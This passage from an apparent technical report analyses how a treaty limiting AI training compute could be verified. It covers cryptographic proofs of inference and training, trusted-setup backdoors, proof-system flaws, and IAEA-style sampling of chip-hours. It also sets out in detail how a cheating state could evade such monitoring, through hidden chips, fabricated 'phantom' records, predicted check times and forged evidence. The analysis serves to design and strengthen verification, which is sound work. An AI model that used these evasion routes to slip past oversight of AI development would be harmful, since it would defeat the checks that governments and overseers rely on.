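A 90 per cent chance of detection would be far too low for a cryptographer who wanted an error of 2⁻¹²⁸, but a government facing sanctions might well find that risk of exposure too high. In Cankaya's summary, cheating is deterred when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. The chance of detection needed, ε, therefore depends on the stakes. Repeated cheating also increases the risk of getting caught. Even with ε = 0.5, a state that had to cheat ten separate times would have only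 a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping detection, provided that each check was independent. Private retries help a cheater because the failures are invisible, whereas a covert adversary can't risk one visible failure.

In Aumann and Lindell's basic version, though, an honest party that detects cheating may have no way to convince anyone else. Gilad Asharov and Claudio Orlandi addressed this in *Calling Out Cheaters* (2012), which introduced covert security with *public verifiability*. When the honest party detects cheating, it obtains a certificate that any outsider can check. A dishonest accuser can't forge a certificate against a party that followed the protocol, except with negligible probability.

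The certificate relies on digital signatures. Each party signs its messages, so the accuser can show outsiders what the accused sent. A cheater that knew it was about to be caught would stop before signing anything incriminating, so Asharov and Orlandi's protocol requires the cheater to hand over the signed evidence before it knows which parts the other side will check.

If a verifier announces, without such a certificate, that a log entry failed its check, the accused state can deny it and suggest that the verifier faked the failure to get out of the agreement. Other governments, which may have to decide whether to join in sanctions, can't repeat the check and will probably believe whichever side they already trusted. After several such disputes, even a true accusation might have little effect.

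Suppose instead that the state signs its logs every day, including the false entries about weather forecasting, and must also sign the inputs for any forecast that the verifier challenges. If a re-run doesn't match the log, a third country with suitable computers can check the signatures and repeat the forecast. The verifier couldn't have invented the contradiction without the state's signing key. Sharing the inputs with other countries may be acceptable for weather data but would not be for model weights, so a real system would need to convince outsiders without giving them the disputed material.

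The certificate proves that the state's key signed messages that contradict each other, but it doesn't establish intent. Cankaya notes that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or faulty evaluation software. The accused state could also say that someone stole its key.

A state that refuses to answer signs nothing, so there may be no contradiction to show. A public log can still let outsiders see who stopped cooperating and when. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe one, an append-only bulletin board that records challenges, replies and missed deadlines.

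### What Anthropic's provable inference covers

So far, the "statement" could be anything a computer can check. What a verifier gains depends on which statement the prover proves. A recent system for *inference* (using a finished model to produce answers) shows how narrow that statement can be.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) starts from the problem that users can't tell which model answered them. A routing service might have substituted a cheaper one, or an attacker might have altered the reply. With FlashProve, the provider publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights and can then prove, for each reply, that the model with those weights produced it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of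 AI development.

Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the prototype worked in tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta, with requests of up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). One H100 chip proves about 110 tokens a second, and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for the protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The team also wrote a slow verifier in Lean that provably accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. A faster C++ verifier, meant for everyday use, agreed with the slow one on every test. The slow verifier would be the better choice in a dispute between governments.

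Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs also has no formal guarantee, but this doesn't weaken soundness, which covers every possible prover, including a buggy or malicious one. A bug in that program could make an honest provider fail verification or leak information about the provider's weights.

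If all of this is in order, here is how far a valid proof would take a verifier in the running example:

| Claim | Does the proof establish it? |
|---|---|
| The model with this fingerprint produced this reply to this prompt | Yes |
| Safety testers examined the same model | Only if they recorded the same fingerprint |
| The reply is accurate or harmless | No |
| The state used fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train the model | No |
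| A particular declared chip produced the reply on a particular day | No |
| No other chips were training a model | No |

Razzaq's list of the uses that Anthropic proposes includes letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference. The proofs could help with this if the verifier also knew how many chips there were and how much inference they could do. If proven replies accounted for all of that capacity, little would be left for training. But the verifier would have to get both figures from another source. The state could also serve customers from 10,000 chips in a hidden building while using 10,000 declared chips for the forbidden training. Every proof would still be valid, because the proofs don't identify the machine that did the work.

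The computing needed for proofs also limits this approach. Pogorelec puts the overhead at about 72 to 94 times the chip time of ordinary inference. At that rate, proving everything that 10,000 chips produced would occupy another 720,000 to 940,000 chips for the same period, which is most of the million chips the state declared. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add only 7 to 9 per cent to the chip time, but the verifier would then be relying on a sample.

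### A proved statement and a true declaration

Proofs about training come closer to what the rule is about, but how close depends on what they certify. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each update to a model followed correctly from the committed data and weights. Another approach proves that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computation this takes doesn't depend on the length of training. That is convenient, but it makes the proof useless for checking a limit on training computation, because the same score could follow 10²⁴ operations or 10²⁶.

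Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do address computation directly. In their design, which is still a proposal with 13 open problems, each step's proof carries a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ the declared maximum.

A run that exceeded its maximum could no longer produce valid proofs. Understating the computation is also fairly easy to catch. If a state used ten times as much data as it had committed to, nine in ten random checks would land on data outside the commitment, so two checks would expose the understatement 99 per cent of the time.

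All of this concerns runs that the state has declared, and proofs about those runs, however many, cannot rule out others. A state could submit valid proofs for 50 permitted runs and carry out a 51st in a building nobody else knows about.

Even for a declared run, the records might not describe what the machines did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a prover that produces all the commitments itself could fabricate a consistent set for "phantom computations". To tie the records to real activity, they propose that the auditor install its own devices on the cables between machines. The prover would then have to show that its declared training accounts for the recorded traffic. The devices can't record traffic between chips inside the same machine, and the paper does not resolve the case in which the prover and the device collude.

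*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies a more abstract form of the same difficulty, in which a computation depends on an outside source, such as a physical experiment or a human judgement. In the paper's mathematical model, zero-knowledge proofs cannot cover all such computations, even if the prover and the verifier can both run for much longer than the computation itself. However, if the source signs each of its answers, efficient zero-knowledge proofs are possible for all such computations.

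For a treaty, the outside source might be a power meter that signs its readings. The state could then prove that the readings fit its declared work without revealing the details of either. But a signature shows only that the meter reported 10 megawatts, not that it was accurate or connected to the right cable.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting that the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety organised, takes a similar view of trusted hardware. When a state controls the data centre, evidence from trusted hardware inside it is unlikely to be enough by itself. Physical measurements taken from outside are probably harder to manipulate in some respects, but they are noisy, so a verifier that combines them with proofs must again weigh missed violations against false alarms.

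## Trusted setups, hidden backdoors and how long cryptography lasts

Some proof systems need a trusted setup, in which somebody uses a secret to generate public numbers, called *parameters*, that the prover and the verifier share. Anyone who keeps the secret can later prove false statements, and nobody can detect this by examining the parameters or the proofs.

### What the secret does

A common type of system turns a computation into polynomials, expressions such as x² or 5x − 6, and checks whether two polynomials are the same. Comparing them at every point would take too long, so the system compares them at one point, s, that nobody should know. Different polynomials can agree at a few points. For example, x² and 5x − 6 are equal when x is 2 or 3 but differ everywhere else.

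In a real system, s is one of roughly 10⁷⁷ numbers, and two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million of them. A cheater who doesn't know s so has at most about a 10⁻⁷¹ chance of passing off a false polynomial as the true one. But if s is 3 and the cheater knows it, they can substitute 5x − 6 for x² and pass every time, because both equal 9 at x = 3.

The setup publishes s, s², s³ and so on, disguised as points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can calculate with the disguised numbers, but no known method can recover s from them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Whoever chose s should then destroy it, but the published points look the same whether or not somebody kept a copy. If the agreement in the running example relied on such a system, a state that knew s could use 10²⁶ operations in a run and produce a valid proof that the total was 10²⁴.

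### Two rivals and one honest participant

The usual protection is a ceremony in which several participants build the secret together. Each picks a random number, multiplies it into the disguised values, destroys it and passes the result on. The final secret is

s = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ,

and recovering it takes every factor. One participant who really destroys their number therefore protects everybody, even if all the others pool theirs. Participants also publish evidence that they did the multiplication properly, which anyone can check in the ceremony's transcript.

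Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016), in *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS*, doubted that this solves the problem. They asked who would take part and why anyone should trust the participants, given evidence that companies had helped the US National Security Agency (NSA) weaken security products. Two rival states have an unusually good answer, because each can take part. If state A contributes a and state B contributes b, then s = ab. A knows that it destroyed a, so it needn't trust B, and the same is true for B.

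The weak point is that B might learn a, either because its spies copy it from A's machine or because A's random number generator is predictable. B already knows b, so it would then have the whole secret. If neutral countries or universities also contribute numbers, B needs those too, and the extra contributions cannot make the result less secure. They also reassure third countries, which might otherwise worry that the two rivals had colluded.

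Some systems also have *updatable* parameters, meaning that anyone can add a contribution after the ceremony and everyone else can check it. *CRS-Updatable Asymmetric Quasi-Adaptive NIZK Arguments* develops such parameters for one family of proofs. One honest contribution, at the start or later, secures both soundness and zero knowledge. A state that found a spy on its ceremony team could therefore contribute again, but this would not secure the proofs it had already accepted.

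The blockchain Ethereum held a much larger ceremony in 2023 for a method called KZG. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) counted 141,416 contributions over 208 days. Fewer people than that took part, since many contributions came from linked accounts, but repeat contributions did no harm. Participants could choose among several independently written programs, so a bug in one would not expose everyone's secret. In 14 special contributions, people took randomness from sources such as an explosion or a satellite, and some used isolated machines that they then wiped and destroyed. Two states could take the same precautions without involving so many people.

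But a ceremony can't protect against a faulty design. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments, launched in 2016 with parameters from a six-person ceremony. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, noticed that the published setup procedure mistakenly produced extra values. Zcash's software left them out, but the ceremony's public transcript included them. Anyone with the transcript could have turned a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another, and created unlimited counterfeit money.

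According to the Electric Coin Company's *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2019), only four people knew of the counterfeiting flaw. They removed the transcript of the trusted setup, falsely said it had been deleted by accident, and hid the fix in an October 2018 upgrade. The public learned of the flaw in February 2019. The design had never had its own security proof, and an outside expert who analysed it in 2015 had found a different mistake but missed this one.

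The attack would have worked even if all six participants had been honest. The company had good reason to fix the flaw once it knew about it, but in a treaty, someone working for the prover might find such a flaw, and the prover would benefit from keeping it secret.

### Numbers that nobody could explain

The NSA designed Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that became both a US and an international standard. Its parameters included two elliptic curve points, P and Q. In 2007 the researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that anyone who knew a number s for which P = sQ could predict the generator's output. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

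Bellare and colleagues write that documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed the generator was part of a systematic NSA effort to subvert standards. They add that Reuters reported the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. They also describe how researchers demonstrated in 2014 that such a backdoor could break TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic.

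A prover that had rigged the verifier's generator in this way would know in advance which training steps it had to leave honest.

Another set of NSA numbers drew suspicion for a quarter of a century and turned out to be ordinary. In 2000 the US standards institute NIST published a set of elliptic curves, each derived from a "seed" that the NSA had supplied without explanation. A hash function turned each seed into a curve, so the agency couldn't choose a curve directly, but it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) points out that the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor gave people good reason to suspect this. The best available story about the seeds' origin was that an NSA employee had hashed a joke sentence about deserving a pay rise and then forgotten the wording.

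Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explained in October how the NSA had generated the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves. The NSA started a standard random number generator from the computer's clock and tried its outputs in turn until one gave a valid curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reimplemented the procedure and got the same seeds.

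This matters because it limits how much choice the NSA had. One theoretical method of planting a weak curve needed about 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from. Valsorda supposes, generously, that the agency could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed:

63 million seconds × 16 ≈ 10⁹ ≈ 2³⁰.

That is about a trillion times too few. The procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the standard contains, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. The factor of 16 allows for this.

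Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway, but Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged confidence in sound cryptography. Between rival states, an unexplained number could do more harm, because a government that wanted to leave an agreement could cite it as a reason. The states can avoid this cheaply by generating such numbers together. Each commits to a random number, both reveal them, and the sum becomes the seed. Neither can steer the result, because each has to choose before seeing the other's number. (A state that disliked the outcome could refuse to reveal its number, so the agreement should treat refusal as a breach.)

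### Why the prover cannot make the parameters alone

Ideally, a proof system would stay sound even if the cheating state generated the parameters itself. Bellare and colleagues proved that no non-interactive system can do this and also be zero-knowledge, except for statements the verifier could easily check without help.

The reason lies in what zero knowledge means. To show that a proof reveals nothing, cryptographers describe a *simulator*, an algorithm that generates the parameters together with a secret and uses the secret to write convincing proofs without the witness. A proof that can be made without the witness can't reveal anything about it. But a cheating prover can also run the simulator, get the secret and try to prove false statements. The attempt would fail only if the simulator's proofs worked for true statements and not for false ones, but then the verifier could run the simulator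 itself to tell true from false, and wouldn't need the prover.

The same paper also shows that a system can have ordinary soundness and still protect the prover's secrets when someone else has corrupted the parameters, although this result relies on a strong assumption. In a two-state agreement, the verifier could then generate the parameters. It would trust the proofs because it had made the parameters itself, and the prover's model weights would stay hidden even if the verifier had cheated. In an ordinary system, a verifier that made the parameters might be able to extract secrets from honest proofs.

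But such proofs would convince only the verifier that made the parameters. A third country could not rule out that this verifier had forged them, so they would be poor evidence in a public dispute. A joint ceremony is better if other governments have to judge the evidence.

Bellare and colleagues also show that soundness can hold even with corrupted parameters if the prover accepts weaker privacy. The prover is then guaranteed only that the verifier can't tell which of two possible witnesses was used. If only one set of weights fits the statement, the prover has no guarantee that those weights stay private.

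### What it costs to have no secret

None of this applies when the verifier asks its questions live, because the verifier supplies its own randomness. Non-interactive systems built on hash functions also have no secret for a participant to keep, because their parameters are public rules that anyone can inspect.

Their proofs are much larger. Zcash's newer proofs, which still depend on a ceremony, take 192 bytes each. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports that the foundation aims by the end of 2026 for proofs of at most 300 kilobytes, with a provable soundness error of 2⁻¹²⁸ ("128-bit security"). That limit is about 1,500 times the size of a Zcash proof. The difference matters on a blockchain, where thousands of computers handle every proof, but it would hardly matter to a treaty verifier, who could fit a million 300-kilobyte proofs on a 300-gigabyte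 disk.

The assumptions are a more serious drawback. Security arguments for these systems treat the hash function as if it gave perfectly random answers, which no real function does. For years, the only known cases where this made the argument fail were artificial. In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that it could also fail for GKR, a well-known system, once the Fiat–Shamir transformation had replaced the verifier's live questions with outputs of the hash function. Whatever hash function the system used, they could write a program that computed the right results but also let a prover "prove" a wrong one. The program computes the hash function itself, so it can calculate the verifier's questions in advance.

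The attack requires control over the program whose output the prover is proving. A verifier should therefore not let the other state write that program alone, even if it gives correct answers in tests.

Hash-based systems also rely on some unproved mathematics. The prover encodes its computation as a long list of numbers using a Reed–Solomon code, which adds redundancy so that a false computation produces a list with errors in many places. The verifier checks a few random entries. To save work, systems mix many lists together and test only the mixture. This is safe as long as a list with many errors produces a mixture with many errors, except with a small probability, a guarantee called a *proximity gap*.

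Mathematicians have proved this guarantee up to a certain proportion of errors, called the Johnson radius. Many designers assumed that it held almost up to a higher limit, called capacity. For a code that makes the list four times as long as the data, the two limits are

Johnson radius = 1 − √(1/4) = 1/2, capacity = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

Roughly, each entry the verifier looks up has a 1/2 chance of exposing a cheater under the proved limit and a 3/4 chance under the assumed one. After 64 entries, the cheater's chance of escaping is 2⁻⁶⁴ under the proved limit and (1/4)⁶⁴ = 2⁻¹²⁸ under the assumed one, so half of the system's advertised 128 bits of security depends on a conjecture. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that deployed systems have their full 128 bits only if the conjectures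 hold.

The strongest version is false. *Action–Orbit FRI Soundness Above the Johnson Radius* (Chai and Fan, 2026) credits three teams with disproving it in late 2025. *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) then gave a detailed proof that the guarantee fails just below capacity for one family of codes. Much of the range between the two limits is still unsettled, and *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the open questions.

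Researchers are also working to raise the level of security that can be proved. In the classical results, the error in the mixing step grows with the length of the list, which reduces security by about 20 bits for a list of a million entries. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) removes that loss by mixing the lists differently. The Ethereum Foundation has also set up a public contest in which people use AI agents to raise the proved security of one test case, and a computer checks every proof.

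A government can insist on the proved figure without waiting for the mathematicians, by having the verifier look up 128 entries instead of 64. This makes that part of the proof about twice as long.

### Quantum computers and AI codebreakers

The INF Treaty, signed in 1987, lasted until 2019. An AI agreement signed today that lasted as long would run to 2058, and elliptic-curve cryptography is unlikely to remain safe until then, because a large enough quantum computer could break it. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, Google estimated in March 2026 that a machine with 1,175 logical (error-corrected) qubits could break one common scheme, when experts had thought it would take at least 20 times as many. The record in July was just under 100 logical qubits.

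Public demonstrations are much further behind. Project Eleven (2026), which runs a prize for such attacks, announced in April that a researcher had broken a 15-bit elliptic-curve key on a quantum computer. That key is short enough for an ordinary laptop to find by trying all 32,768 possibilities. Keys in everyday use are typically 256 bits long.

Even if every participant in a trusted setup ceremony destroyed their number, a state with a powerful quantum computer could calculate s from the public parameters. It could then forge proofs for as long as the verifier kept accepting the proof system.

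Google's announcement also showed how easily a proof system can go wrong in practice. The company kept its method secret and instead published a zero-knowledge proof that it had one. A team led by Keegan Ryan soon found that the same system could prove false claims, including that the attack needed no Toffoli gates, which are basic logical operations it can't work without. Google corrected the flaw in April.

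AI has made such mistakes much quicker to find. In May 2026 the security researcher Taylor Hornby used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to examine Orchard, a newer part of Zcash that needs no trusted setup. A day after the model's release, Hornby found that one check did not enforce the rule it appeared to, so an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit money. The flaw had been there since May 2022. In July, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) described in *AI meets Cryptography 2* how their company's AI auditor had found a similar error in a library for OpenVM, another proof system.

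Developers repaired Orchard within days, but Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) admit in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that cryptography alone cannot show whether anyone had used the flaw during those four years. They think this is unlikely, partly because few people had the skill to find the flaw. That argument is much weaker when the possible cheater is a state with its own codebreakers and AI models. A treaty verifier in this position would have four years of valid-looking proofs and no way to pick out the false ones. It would have to fall back on other evidence, such as power readings and chip counts.

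Cryptography that resists quantum computers may have weaknesses of its own. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies urged organisations to adopt it faster, though officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to existing systems. In *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps*, Baird (2026) links the new urgency to recent AI research, including Anthropic's work on lattice cryptography, the basis of several of the main replacements. Anthropic says its findings pose no practical threat today. Even so, a treaty that moved all its cryptography to lattices would still depend on an uncertain assumption about long-term security.

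### What has to last

Some of a treaty's cryptography has to hold for decades and some only for days. If an inspected state hands over encrypted records, the other side can store them and decrypt them once someone finds a way to break the encryption, and no later fix can protect the copies it already holds. A proof that a run stayed below 10²⁵ operations has to resist forgery only until the verifier has checked it. If someone breaks the proof system ten years later, the result still stands, provided the verifier can show when it received the proof.

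| Material | How long its protection must last | If the cryptography fails too early |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights or site plans | As long as they are valuable | The other side reads its stored copies |
| Proof about a training run | Until the verifier has checked it | A false proof may pass |
| Commitment to training records | Until the last possible challenge | The prover can swap the records |
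| Signed evidence of cheating | Until any dispute is over | The accused can say that someone forged the signature |

A commitment can permanently guarantee that the prover cannot swap the committed file or that nobody can work out what the file is, but not both. If many different files fit the fingerprint, no computer could ever work out which one the prover had, but a very powerful prover could swap one for another. If only one file fits, the prover can never swap it, but a future computer might work out what it was. For model weights, a fingerprint that many files fit is usually the better choice, because the weights may have to stay secret for decades, while the verifier can finish its challenges within months.

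### What negotiators can choose

The simplest choice is for inspectors to ask questions live wherever they can, which removes both the setup and the Fiat–Shamir transformation. Where proofs must be non-interactive, the agreement can require proofs from two unrelated systems and accept a declaration only if both pass. Chowdhary (2026), in *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro*, reports that the blockchain company LayerZero can now produce proofs with either a hash-based or a lattice-based method, so requiring two systems is technically realistic. If each system had a 10 per cent chance of failing during the treaty, and the failures were independent, the chance that both failed would be 1 per cent.

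They may not be independent. If both systems use the same badly written rule, as in Orchard, a false statement will pass both, so a separate team should also write the rules for each system. A second system also makes a leak more likely, because either one could expose the secret. If two independent systems each had a 10 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 19 per cent. A state with very sensitive weights might therefore accept the second system only if its secrecy doesn't depend on an assumption that someone could later break.

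Negotiators can also set dates in the treaty for replacing cryptographic systems, perhaps every five years, and require earlier replacement if a system's proved security falls below an agreed figure. A joint technical committee would need the power to make the change, since reopening the treaty each time would let either side bargain over something else. The treaty should also specify what the states do between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. They could suspend the affected proofs and allow extra inspections in their place. The rule would have to apply whichever side found the flaw, and it should protect researchers who report one against their own government's wishes.

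## Setting the chance of detection and the number of checks

Even with sound cryptography, a verifier has the resources to check only part of what the other state did, so someone has to decide how many checks are enough. The IAEA has done this for nuclear material for decades. Before inspecting, it decides how much missing material would matter, how soon inspectors should detect the loss, and how likely they should be to detect it.

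### The IAEA's detection goals

The amount that matters is the *significant quantity*, which the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before it can go into a weapon. These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing.

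The time allowed depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. It assumes the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

The 2001 edition of the IAEA Safeguards Glossary lists goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a sudden diversion: one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal was a compromise, since a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in about a week.

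Inspectors commonly plan for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detection. The 2001 edition gave only 20 and 90 per cent. The IAEA warns that the chance they achieve may be lower than planned, because an inspector can pick the right container and still fail to see that something is wrong with it.

A one-month goal would be slightly too slow to stop the 29-day run in the running example. If the state used 100,000 chips, the verifier would have less than three days.

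### From a goal to a sample

Suppose a store contains 200 containers, each declared to hold 2 kg of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kg has to empty four of them. If inspectors measure n containers at random, each empty one has a chance of about 1 − n/200 of escaping the sample, so all four escape with probability (1 − n/200)⁴. Setting this equal to the chance of failure that the inspectors will accept, and solving for n, gives the IAEA's formula:

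n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and d is the smallest number of items the state must falsify to get a significant quantity. For 90 per cent detection β is 0.1, so

n ≈ 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 87.5,

which inspectors round up to 88. They would need only 32 measurements for 50 per cent and 11 for 20 per cent.

Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula approximates the exact probability of selecting at least one falsified item. The approximation makes little difference here, since the exact answer is 87.

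The formula also treats all the containers as equally full, which matters more. Jaech and Donoho (1989) acknowledged in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this is rarely quite true. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* considers a state that exploits the variation by emptying as few containers as possible. If half the containers in the store held 3 kg and half held 1 kg, the state could take 9 kg from three containers, and the same 88 measurements would have an 83 per cent chance of detecting this.

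If the verifier picks logged jobs at random, a cheating state can hide its training run inside a few enormous jobs, which are unlikely to be picked. The verifier should instead pick random hours of chip time, so that a job a thousand times larger is a thousand times as likely to be checked.

### Ten checks a day

In the running example, an item can be one hour of one chip's work. The state's million chips do about 694 million chip-hours of work in 29 days. The hidden run takes up 6.94 million of these, or 1 per cent. These chip-hours are the dirty work, which we assume the state has logged as weather forecasting.

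Each random check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on clean work, so the chance that n checks all miss is 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. If a check might also fail to recognise dirty work when it finds some, the calculation becomes

n = ln β ÷ ln(1 − qf), rounded up,

where f is the dirty share of chip time and q is the chance that a check recognises a dirty sample.

| Hidden run | Chance of recognising a dirty sample | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
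|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips for 29 days (1% dirty) | 100% | 299 | 459 |
| 10,000 chips for 29 days (1% dirty) | 50% | 598 | 919 |
| 1,000 chips for 289 days (0.1% dirty) | 100% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1,000 chips for 289 days (0.1% dirty) | 50% | 5,990 | 9,209 |

The formula doesn't include the number of chips in the country. If 1 per cent of the work is dirty, 299 checks are enough whether the country has one million chips or ten million. But the significant violation has a fixed size, so a run that is 1 per cent of the work in a country with one million chips would be only 0.1 per cent in a country with ten million, and the verifier would need 2,995 checks for the same chance of detecting it.

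The slow run also needs 2,995 checks, but it is not much safer for the cheater, because the verifier has ten times as long to make them. In both cases the verifier needs about ten checks a day, because the hidden run takes 6.94 million chip-hours however the state spreads them out. A verifier that checks one chip-hour in every 2.3 million will hit the run three times on average, and the chance of no hits is then about 5 per cent. An agreement could therefore specify a daily rate of checks, which would cover both fast and slow runs.

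The chance of detection rises gradually during the run. At 10 checks a day, it is about 78 per cent at the halfway point and reaches 95 per cent only at the end. To reach 95 per cent by the halfway point, the verifier would need about 20 checks a day.

Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Re-running 299 chip-hours would occupy one trusted chip for less than two weeks. Real checks may take far more chip time, since a chip in a large job depends on data from many others, and the verifier might have to repeat the work of those chips too. But even if every check took 10,000 chips for an hour, the total would be about 0.4 per cent of the state's chip time.

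### What breaks the calculation

These figures assume that the state can't predict which hours will be checked. If it learns in advance when half of the 299 checks will happen, it can avoid violations in those hours, and the chance that the other 150 or so will detect it is only 78 per cent. If it can predict all the checks, the chance of detection is zero.

At factories that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA has the operator submit its records almost as the work happens, and inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates. The operator therefore commits to an account before it knows whether anyone will check it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the same order in their design for verifying training runs.

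Inspectors also have to consider that a state may move items between sites so that they are counted twice. A nuclear plant that is missing material might borrow some from another plant during an inspection, so the IAEA sometimes inspects several sites at once. Chips are easier to move than plutonium, and a state could show inspectors the same 10,000 chips in two halls.

The samples also leave out undeclared chips, and there may be many of them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025, in breach of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power for AI. China could declare these chips under an agreement, but the verifier would have poor sales records to check the declaration against. If the state in the running example had 660,000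 undeclared chips, it could use them to carry out 66 hidden runs at once.

A further problem is that checks can all fail for the same reason. The figure of 598 assumes that each dirty sample has its own separate 50 per cent chance of passing. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance that the state has found a way of forging records that beats every check. Then the 598 checks would detect the run only about half the time, and another 10,000 of the same kind would make almost no difference. If c is the chance of such a common failure,

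detection probability ≤ 1 − c,

however many checks the verifier makes.

To get past this limit, the verifier needs a different kind of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If one layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing completely, adding a second that independently catches the run half the time would raise the chance of detection from about 50 to 75 per cent. However, they say it is unclear how effective whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence are, so nobody can do this calculation with real figures for those layers.

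The cheater could also spread its cheating thinly across every sample. If it found a way to train a model in short bursts, it might take 36 seconds from each chip-hour and report that its ordinary jobs needed the full hour. Every check would then examine a falsified chip-hour, but the discrepancy in each would be only 1 per cent. The IAEA faces the same problem when a state removes a little material from many containers, and deals with it by combining many quick measurements with a few very precise ones.

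Averaging also helps. If the verifier's timing of a job typically has a random error of 2 per cent, one measurement can't reveal a 1 per cent discrepancy. Averaging over 299 jobs shrinks the error to about 0.12 per cent, which makes the discrepancy obvious. But averaging doesn't remove an error that is the same every time, so a state that had corrupted the reference measurements would still pass.

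### How much detection deters a state

Whether a 95 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a covert adversary depends on the stakes. Let G be the state's gain if nobody detects the violation, L its loss if somebody does, and p the probability of detection. On average, cheating brings the state

(1 − p)G − pL.

A state that cares only about this average will comply if the result is negative, which means that

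p > G/(G + L).

The necessary probability depends only on the ratio of the gain to the loss:

| Gain compared with loss | Detection probability needed | Checks needed if 1% of the work is dirty |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 20% | 23 |
| Equal | 50% | 69 |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 230 |
| 99 times as large | 99% | 459 |
| 999 times as large | 99.9% | 688 |

By this calculation, even the IAEA's lowest level, 20 per cent, could deter a state that would lose more than four times as much if caught as it would gain if it succeeded. But a government might believe that the first state to develop much more capable AI would gain lasting military dominance. It would then value that dominance far more than it feared any sanctions, and p would have to be close to 1 to deter it.

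If the checks fail independently, about 230 more are enough to deter cheating each time the prize becomes ten times larger. Extra checks do not protect against a common failure, though. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the state has a forgery method that beats every check, p can never exceed 95 per cent, and a state that values the prize at more than 19 times the loss will still cheat, however many checks the verifier makes.

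The formula also assumes that a state loses the prize when it gets caught. If the verifier detects the run only after it has finished, the state may keep the model and suffer the penalty as well. Cheating then brings G − pL on average, and deterrence requires

p > G/L.

Suppose a state would gain 100 by cheating and lose 150 if caught. If detection comes in time to deny the gain, it deters the state when its probability is above 40 per cent. If it comes too late to do so, the probability has to be above 67 per cent. If the loss is smaller than the gain, even certain detection won't deter a state that expects to finish cheating before it is caught.

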